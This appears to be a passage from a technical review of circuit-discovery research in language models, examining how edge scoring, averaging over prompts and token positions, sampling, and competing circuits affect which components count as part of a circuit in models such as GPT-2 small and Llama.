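The redundancy between the duplicate-token and induction heads fits the account of Wang and colleagues, in which these heads signal the repeated name by two separate routes. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads fits too, since one group passes the signal to the other. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but in their own figures both such groups have more synergy than redundancy. This seems to conflict with the finding that OR gates almost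 always join heads with the same role, but that study's gates describe how edges combine at a single component, while the pair scores describe effects on the final output. The pair scores are also maxima over 256 contexts, so they show that an interaction occurs in some partly ablated state and may overstate its usual strength.

Aghilar and colleagues report that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 are almost undetectable when tested singly. Added alone, they changed the logit difference by −0.05, −0.24 and −0.02, but in their most favourable contexts they raised it by 0.53, 0.78 and 0.44. Heads 9.9 and 10.0 are name movers, which have little useful to copy until other heads have marked the repeated name. Head 10.0 does not quite fit the description, because its single score is about as large as that of S-inhibition head 7.3 (0.22), with the opposite sign. Ranking heads by absolute score would therefore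 detect it, although ranking them by signed score would not.

These single scores also come from adding one head while the other nine are ablated, which resembles denoising. Ordinary noising removes a head from the intact model and can give a very different result, especially for heads that depend on others. Other one-at-a-time methods might therefore still detect the three heads, and path patching had already found both name movers.

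Even a complete table of pairs can miss some interactions. Aghilar and colleagues consider a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the missing inputs take random values, knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. Some standard measures of pairwise interaction are then zero for every pair, whereas under the head-by-head definition, each input has synergy. However, the number of subsets this definition requires doubles with every added component, which is manageable for ten heads but not for the whole IOI circuit.

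The choice of ten heads also affects the results for the name movers. None of the eight backup heads is among the ten, so the backups stayed active throughout and could compensate when the name movers were ablated. This may be why adding a name mover alone had so little effect, and why head 9.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21 in its least favourable context. Wang and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind in their minimality test.

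## Membership that changes with the inputs

To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average each edge's scores over a dataset of prompts and select edges by their averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaging assumes the model processes every prompt in the same way. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the procedure still returns a single circuit.

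### Averaging over prompts

Positive and negative effects on different prompts cancel in the mean score but not in the mean absolute score, which ignores signs. Edge A in the table is the earlier example of an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts by the same amount on the other half. Edge B has a small positive effect on every prompt. Edge C has no effect, but a noisy estimator gives it scores of 0.4 and −0.4.

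| Edge | Score on half the prompts | Score on the other half | Mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the circuit can include only one edge, ranking by mean score selects B, while ranking by mean absolute score selects A. If it can include two, ranking by mean absolute score also selects C. C has no effect, but the errors in its scores no longer cancel once their signs are removed. The mean shows whether an edge helps overall, and the mean absolute score shows whether it matters on individual prompts. Hanna and colleagues also rank edges by absolute score, but they take the absolute value after averaging, so A would still score 0. The sign filter that Nikankin's team used would discard A because its effect is inconsistent.

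Ranking edges by their median score instead of the mean can select quite different edges. Méloux and colleagues tried both rules on year completion in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters. Summing the scores, which ranks edges in the same order as the mean, gave a circuit of 16 edges, and the median gave one of 10. Their overlaps with a third circuit imply that they share at most 3 edges. Each circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 20% of prompts. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the two rules selected the same 20 edges.

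### Merging token positions

Most automatic methods also add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so the edge is in the circuit either at every position or at none. But the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand includes each head only at particular positions.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that adding an edge's scores across positions can cause. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops out of the circuit, even if no other edge has a larger effect at any position. Adding scores can also favour edges with modest scores at many positions. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, because the totals are 2 and 3.

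Haklay and colleagues measured the cancellation by ranking the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. They measured the second error by comparing a ranking that used the sum of absolute scores over positions with one that used only the largest, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed. When they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, less than 4% differed, so sampling explains little of either result.

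Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each component a separate node at every token position. It also adds edges between positions, because an attention head reads keys and values from earlier positions. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces a single key, value or query with the corresponding one from the corrupted prompt and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the metric, as EAP does for ordinary edges.

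Scoring edges separately at each token position works directly only if every prompt has the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over prompts. A person or a language model can write the schema. The language model does better if it is also given a rough estimate of which tokens matter most to the model under study.

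On year completion in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to be about as faithful. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every token. But these prompts have only about a dozen tokens, so counting would explain only a factor of roughly ten. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes than ordinary ones on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

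The choice of schema also affects membership. For year completion, one automatically generated schema put all four digits of the starting year in a single span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. The circuit with the undivided year was less faithful than the human schema's circuit at small sizes and more faithful at large ones. All prompts must also contain the same spans in the same order, so a schema that labels the two IOI names as "repeated" and "not repeated" could not combine prompts that begin "Mary and John" with prompts that begin "John and Mary".

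### Variation between samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores in GPT-2 small separately for each IOI and year-completion prompt. An edge's scores often had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this variation comes from the model and the prompts. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to noise from the estimator. However, EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact ones, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because their mean was lower by a larger proportion. Part of the increase may therefore come from EAP underestimating effects rather than from added noise. The exact calculation was too slow to repeat on larger models, so only the GPT-2 small results separate the model's variation from the estimator's.

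A circuit can be stable even if its edge scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. If the two are equal, the standard error is 3.2%. Errors of this size affect only whether edges close to the cut-off are included. Sampling error matters more if the dataset is small or if many edges have similar scores.

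To see how the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original data. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts, but did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, which are very simple.

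| Task and model | Bootstrap datasets | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Year completion, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year completion, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
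| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |

The overall averages are 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, but the paraphrase average covers only five of the eight rows. On those five rows, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is uninformative because that circuit has only one edge.

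Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. The comparison only weakly supports this. A bootstrap dataset is meant to imitate a fresh sample from the same source, so bootstrap and new datasets should give similar overlaps. The large gap between the overlaps suggests that the datasets also differed in size or content. The circuits' accuracy also suggests this. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, while circuits from new datasets disagreed on 15%.

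Some of the circuits are also very small. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG selected a seven-edge circuit that disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Replacing two of seven edges lowers the overlap to 5/9, or 56%. Low overlap between such circuits is weak evidence about the stability of a circuit that does explain the behaviour. The small sizes may also explain why the overlaps in GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the clusters may arise because several circuits meet the selection criteria, but add that a few edges near the cut-off could also produce them.

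Méloux and colleagues also varied how they corrupted the prompts, adding random noise to the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode the tokens) at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The components selected in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. They note that increasing the strength changes the question from which components respond to small disturbances to which respond to large ones.

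A better estimator can reduce some of the sampling variation. Wu and colleagues compared CEAP, their conductance-based method, with EAP-IG on IOI, year completion and subject-verb agreement. They used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped at many circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about the same amount. They plot the results for each template separately and don't report an average gain.

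CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so CEAP did not gain stability by repeatedly selecting edges irrelevant to the task. But the comparison used one template at a time, so it does not show that CEAP's circuits are stable when the wording varies.

### Different circuits for different wordings

Wu and colleagues also used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from many templates, and their circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Averaging over all the prompts would combine the two groups into one circuit.

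A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. Wu and colleagues found separate circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", with an overlap of 12.6%. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong one. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.224, so the wrong form was more likely. The second prompt's circuit transferred much better, giving a difference of 0.257 on the first prompt, against 0.353 for the full model.

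The groups are not always distinct. For year completion, Wu and colleagues found that the circuits formed a continuum across templates that appear to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. Any division of such prompts into groups would be partly arbitrary, and so would deciding which circuits include an edge that gradually becomes more important along the continuum.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with ACC++, a method that uses neither patching nor corrupted prompts. ACC++ uses a single run of the model to trace why each attention head attends where it does. It splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution into the directions to which the head's attention is sensitive. A contribution along one direction is called a signal.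 ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads they came from.

The IOI circuits formed well-defined clusters by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names mattered most, whereas Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. Heads also received systematically different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues tried IOI in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals were often specific to a language. A head can therefore belong to the circuit for every prompt while its role changes, and a list of components would not show that change. Membership also has a slightly different meaning here, because ACC++ selects signals for their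 effect on attention rather than their direct effect on the output.

Differences in membership do not prove that the circuits work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges but appeared to do the same computation. A more direct test is to run the circuit from one set of prompts on another set. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of prompt sets in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both sets in a pair belonged to the same task but differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. They counted a transfer as failed if the other set's circuit was less faithful than the set's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

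| Task | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, a model is given a list of objects and the boxes they are in, and must recall which object is in a given box. In Qwen, a circuit for prompts that ask about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

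The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way results may have a milder explanation, which is that one set of prompts needs everything the other needs and more. Its circuit would then work on both sets, while the other set's circuit would work only on its own prompts. Rai and colleagues mention both this explanation and partly overlapping mechanisms, but the test does not distinguish between them.

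Overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. Two circuits can therefore differ on nearly half of their combined edges and still work on each other's prompts.

### A faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues combined prompts from two tasks in equal numbers to see what averaging does when the mechanisms clearly differ. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the combined dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit specialised for that task.

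Each of the three circuits contained 5% of the model's edges. Of the edges in the combined circuit, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The combined circuit is mostly a mixture of the other two, which is not evident from its high faithfulness. The same could happen within a single task if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. An edge in the circuit might then matter on only some of the prompts.

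### Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

An otherwise faithful circuit can score very poorly on single prompts, perhaps because averaging selects edges that suit some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by finding a separate circuit for each prompt, which removes any influence from the rest of the dataset, but some scores were still extreme. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, faithfulness was about 20 away from its ideal value of 1, although most prompts from the same template scored well.

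Most of these extreme values come from the formula. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in the metric, from the corrupted to the clean prompt, divided by the full model's change. If the model's change is 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.042, faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.04. If the model's change is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, faithfulness is 0.8, although the difference is larger, at 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that prompts on which the full model's change was close to zero tended to have the worst faithfulness, while the plain difference between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts.

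They also found that these prompts need more edges to reach the same faithfulness. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the increase comes from the edges that already contribute most. Suppose these leading edges contribute 0.50 to a strong response and the rest contribute 0.05, while for a weak response the contributions are 0.05 and 0.04. A circuit containing only the leading edges then captures 91% of the strong response but only 56% of the weak one.

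Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, much as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, so that prompts with a weak response have little influence. This removes the extreme ratios but can hide genuine failures. When Wu and colleagues used the "senators" circuit on the "teachers" prompt, the preference for the correct verb changed by 0.34 and reversed, which is too large a change to be explained by a small denominator.

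### Whether a task has one circuit

Researchers disagree about what to do if a circuit depends on the prompt's wording. Franco and colleagues argue that per-prompt circuits are practical to study at scale, and they describe one kind of circuit for each family of prompts. Under this approach, an edge belongs to the circuit for a family of prompts, not to a circuit for IOI in general.

Wu and colleagues object that a task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates. Researchers can never test them all, so a complete circuit for the task may be impossible to find. They consider this a practical problem for anyone who alters a circuit to change a model's behaviour, because the change may fail or have the opposite effect on an untested template.

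However, an unlimited number of templates could still share a limited number of circuits. The many subject-verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small produced only two clearly separate groups. Wu and colleagues do not estimate how often a new template requires a circuit unlike those already known. If new circuits become rare after a few dozen templates, a catalogue of prompt families could describe most of what the model does, though it would still not guarantee that an intervention works on every prompt.

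Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They estimate every edge's score on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns of scores, and then apply an existing discovery method to each cluster. The clustering does not require template labels. Across four tasks and three models, the circuits found for different clusters were faithful to different prompts. Errors in the estimated scores can also affect the clustering. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be checked by testing each circuit on the other clusters.

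Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would have a single circuit by definition, but the task's boundaries would depend on the discovery method and the cut-off. The definition would also separate prompts that people regard as the same problem, such as two IOI sentences with the names in a different order.

Another possible remedy is to train models that use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on models that Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero, a method known to make circuits smaller. If the circuits had shrunk because the model had merged separate mechanisms, circuits for different templates should overlap more. The tests used two Python tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges.

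| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. But the sparse model closest to the ordinary one in performance, with 3.7 million nonzero weights, had lower overlap than the ordinary model on quotation marks and the same overlap on "else" and "elif". Overlap between the two tasks also increased with sparsity. A model with fewer nonzero weights may have to reuse the same components for unrelated purposes, so higher overlap between templates does not show that it has learned a single method for the task. Wu and colleagues conclude there is no strong evidence that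 sparse training solves the problem, but they leave closer study of the models' mechanisms to later work.

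## When different circuits pass the same tests

Several circuits for the same behaviour can pass the same tests, even when the model and prompts stay fixed. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate circuit. Language models are too large for this, so researchers who study them deliberately search for a second circuit or compare the results of repeated searches. They disagree about what the alternatives mean.

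### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logic gates. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first" and output 1 if either holds. An explanation of the network therefore has to specify which intermediate gates it computes and which neurons compute them.

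The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and listed the ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input, made the same replacement in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and the algorithm still gave the same output.

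Uniqueness failed at all four places where it could have held.

| What might have been unique | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits made no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Each circuit had 536 on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried matched perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | The two algorithms had 159 perfect locations between them |

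The first two rows give 45,543 combinations of circuit and interpretation. That number probably overstates the variety, because the same circuit with and without an idle connection would count as two. The third row understates the variety, because the researchers tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they could have tested at that depth.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has far more to learn, so the toy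 results do not show which effect would be stronger.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would settle which circuit is right. Choosing the sparsest circuit would mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. They also question whether an explanation always has to be unique, since one that predicts behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough.

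### Two IOI circuits that share 96 edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, the mask method that sets all excluded edges to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges. If R is the set of edges already in use, E the set of all edges and lₑ the adjustable number behind the mask of edge e, then

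overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and three other terms, which reward circuits that give correct answers, are sparse, and break the behaviour when removed (completeness).

For IOI, the first circuit has 1,158 edges and the second has 1,289, and they share 96. Both pick the right name on every sentence in the dataset, which contains only sentences the full model gets right. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 ÷ 32,491), so the circuits share about twice as many as expected by chance. The penalty accounts for much of the difference between them. Without it, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, compared with 4.1% here.

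The circuits look more alike when compared by components instead of edges. They share 64% of the components found in either. But each circuit includes around 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the components.

Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for several grammar tasks and for Python documentation, with overlaps between 5% and 11% and accuracies above 91%. They then extended the IOI search to 20 circuits, which average about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together these circuits use 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appear in all 20. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

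The 11 edges shared by all 20 circuits matter more than their small number suggests. If the circuits were random sets of edges of the same size, the chance of even one edge appearing in all of them would be practically zero. A circuit made of only these 11 edges picks the right name more than 90% of the time, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit add less than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

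An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a working circuit of three. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. This path alone chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The full model's accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher when any one of the three edges is removed, but falls to about 31% when any two are removed. This is odd for a path, because removing one edge should already stop whatever the path carries, and it is unclear what these edges do in the full model.

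When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges together, their search found no circuit for IOI with an accuracy above 80%. It did find sparse, accurate circuits without those edges when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. So no single edge is indispensable, but whether the model can do without all three depends on whether the two name orders count as one task.

### Whether the model uses these circuits

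A search over so many possible subsets of edges might find one that can do the task in a way the model normally does not. Optimising the masks for correct answers would be as likely to select that subset as the one the model normally uses.

The three-edge circuit looks like an example. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it cannot distinguish between positions and should spread its attention evenly. Because "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. This explanation is an inference from the wiring, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, the circuit succeeds because the wrong name occurs more often, and it uses a head that lowers the right answer's score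 in the intact model. Its accuracy would then be evidence of what this path can do in isolation, but very little evidence of how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence.

The best available evidence on whether the two large circuits are independent comes from removing one of them. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect it to keep the model working.

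One could defend the second circuit on the grounds that the 96 missing edges may be essential to both circuits, or that the roughly 30,000 edges in neither circuit may interfere with the second when they are active. The test is also biased, because the completeness term rewards this result. A fairer test would remove only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit. Until someone tries this, the results show that GPT-2 small contains two subgraphs that can each perform IOI, but they do not establish Chen and colleagues' stronger claim that both are at work during normal operation.

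Circuits can also vary without learned masks. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, the resulting IOI circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. The average circuit had 353 edges, so about half of its edges were common to every run and the rest depended on an arbitrary ordering. This is still much closer agreement than the overlap-penalised search gave.

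### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that very different circuits must exist under certain conditions. They assume each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, whichever other edges are present, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more ways to choose the edges than there are distinguishable sums, at least two choices must produce nearly the same logits. If the full model's margin for its answer is wide enough, small differences in the logits will not change that answer.

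Fixed contributions rule out the AND and OR combinations that make membership difficult, and the proof also leaves out layer normalisation. A more serious limitation is that matching sums only make the two circuits resemble each other, so both could be equally wrong. The proof avoids this by assuming that a pruned circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, which is a large part of what a discovery method has to achieve.

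Each additional prompt also makes the counting step's condition harder to meet. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each head and MLP block, so there are fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any given size. If each logit can take only ten distinguishable values and the task involves two logits per prompt, 23 prompts give 10⁴⁶ possible outcomes, and the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits will match. Requiring the two circuits to overlap little makes the condition even stricter. The proof helps explain why alternative circuits might be common, but the case for them in real models depends on the experiments.

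### Circuits for common and rare words

If different circuits are samples of one mechanism, they should be interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on the copying task where they had found that repeated extractions give different edges. Each prompt contains five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to supply the target. They built four word sets, each from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times on each pairing of five Pythia models with the five word sets, which produced 75 circuits.

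The circuits show only slight signs of specialising by frequency. Circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and the difference is statistically reliable. But in Pythia-1.4B the average overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the disagreement between bands would have arisen anyway from repeating the extraction.

To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five sets of circuits and added those found for only one band. Edges that do something specific to rare words should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Across all five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. The band-specific edges achieved nothing on their own, and only 1–2% of them reappeared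 in all three extractions.

Which edges count as shared depends on how strictly one defines sharing. The edges found in all five sets recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The edges found in at least three of the five sets close at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. A strict intersection drops an edge if even one circuit takes a different route, so it can miss most of what the circuits have in common. The 11 edges common to all 20 IOI circuits may likewise leave out much of what those circuits share.

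The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Edges specific to one frequency band again helped the other bands almost as much as their own (94–99%).

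A null result like this could also mean that the tests cannot detect specialisation. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP blocks. The usual analysis clearly separated the two rules in all six. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

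The control shows that the tests can detect a complete change of mechanism. It is weaker evidence that they can detect subtle differences, because the two rules use different kinds of component. On the copying task, the researchers estimate that they could reliably detect an advantage of about one to three percentage points for a circuit's own band. They did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

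### Keeping selected edges or whole components

Earlier work could overlook these differences partly because of how it tested circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If the search selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, an edge-level test corrupts the other 99, while a source-level test leaves them intact.

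A source-level test can make an inadequate list of edges look nearly perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five sets reach an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gain of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gain is 22 points. These shared edges are only part of a circuit, and a full circuit would have less room to improve.

A source-level test would also hide the disagreement between the two large IOI circuits. Each circuit involves around 70% of the components in GPT-2 small, so the test would restore most of the network for either one. Researchers who both report and test membership by component may therefore find stable, faithful circuits where they would find several competing ones if they analyzed the same model by edge. Both levels of analysis are valid, but claims about edges require edge-level tests.

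### Different neurons that change the same answer

Yavuz instead studied uniqueness by asking how many ways there are to disrupt an answer. He was responding to an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The example does not show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

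Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to work out that the character is Simba, then name Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

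Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. The table shows the size of the smallest successful subset and how often two successful subsets shared no neurons.

| Model | Answers that changed | Smallest successful subset, median (range) | Questions with two disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
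| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

The full set of 12 neurons was therefore rarely necessary. Disjoint subsets were more common when the margin between the right answer's logit and the intermediate answer's was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off came from inspecting the Qwen results and the questions with small margins may differ in other ways.

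Simple arithmetic could produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons reverse the answer, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the margin differs. In the data, adding up the neurons' individual effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets, so this explanation is plausible.

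Disjoint subsets that change an answer are also weaker evidence of alternative mechanisms than disjoint circuits that produce an answer. If a single mechanism has two essential steps, disrupting either one breaks it, so two disjoint subsets can each disrupt the same mechanism. Some of the effect here was general disruption, since activations from a different two-step question, which contain nothing about Simba, still lowered the margin by 85–92% in the typical case. The analysis also covers only the 12 neurons chosen for each question, so a question with no disjoint subsets among them might have some elsewhere in the model.

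### One mechanism, several, or too weak a test

These results have three possible explanations. The model may have one mechanism that different searches sample in different ways. It may have several mechanisms, each sufficient for the task. Or the criteria may be too weak to distinguish circuits that reflect the model's normal computation from circuits that merely give the right answers.

For the copying task, the first reading fits best. The circuits largely work on one another's prompts, their differences mostly vanish when the extraction is repeated, and a looser definition of the core recovers nearly all of their performance. There is also no sign of a second, fully independent mechanism, since removing the circuit cut accuracy to 0.44% or less in all 75 cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that their results cannot rule out redundancy within the model, because testing for it directly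 would require targeted removal of several circuits.

The pairs of IOI circuits support the second reading less than they seem to. Backup heads show that GPT-2 small has some redundancy, but much of their effect appears only after the model is damaged. The removal test on the first IOI circuit is also evidence against independent mechanisms, though it has the bias already described.

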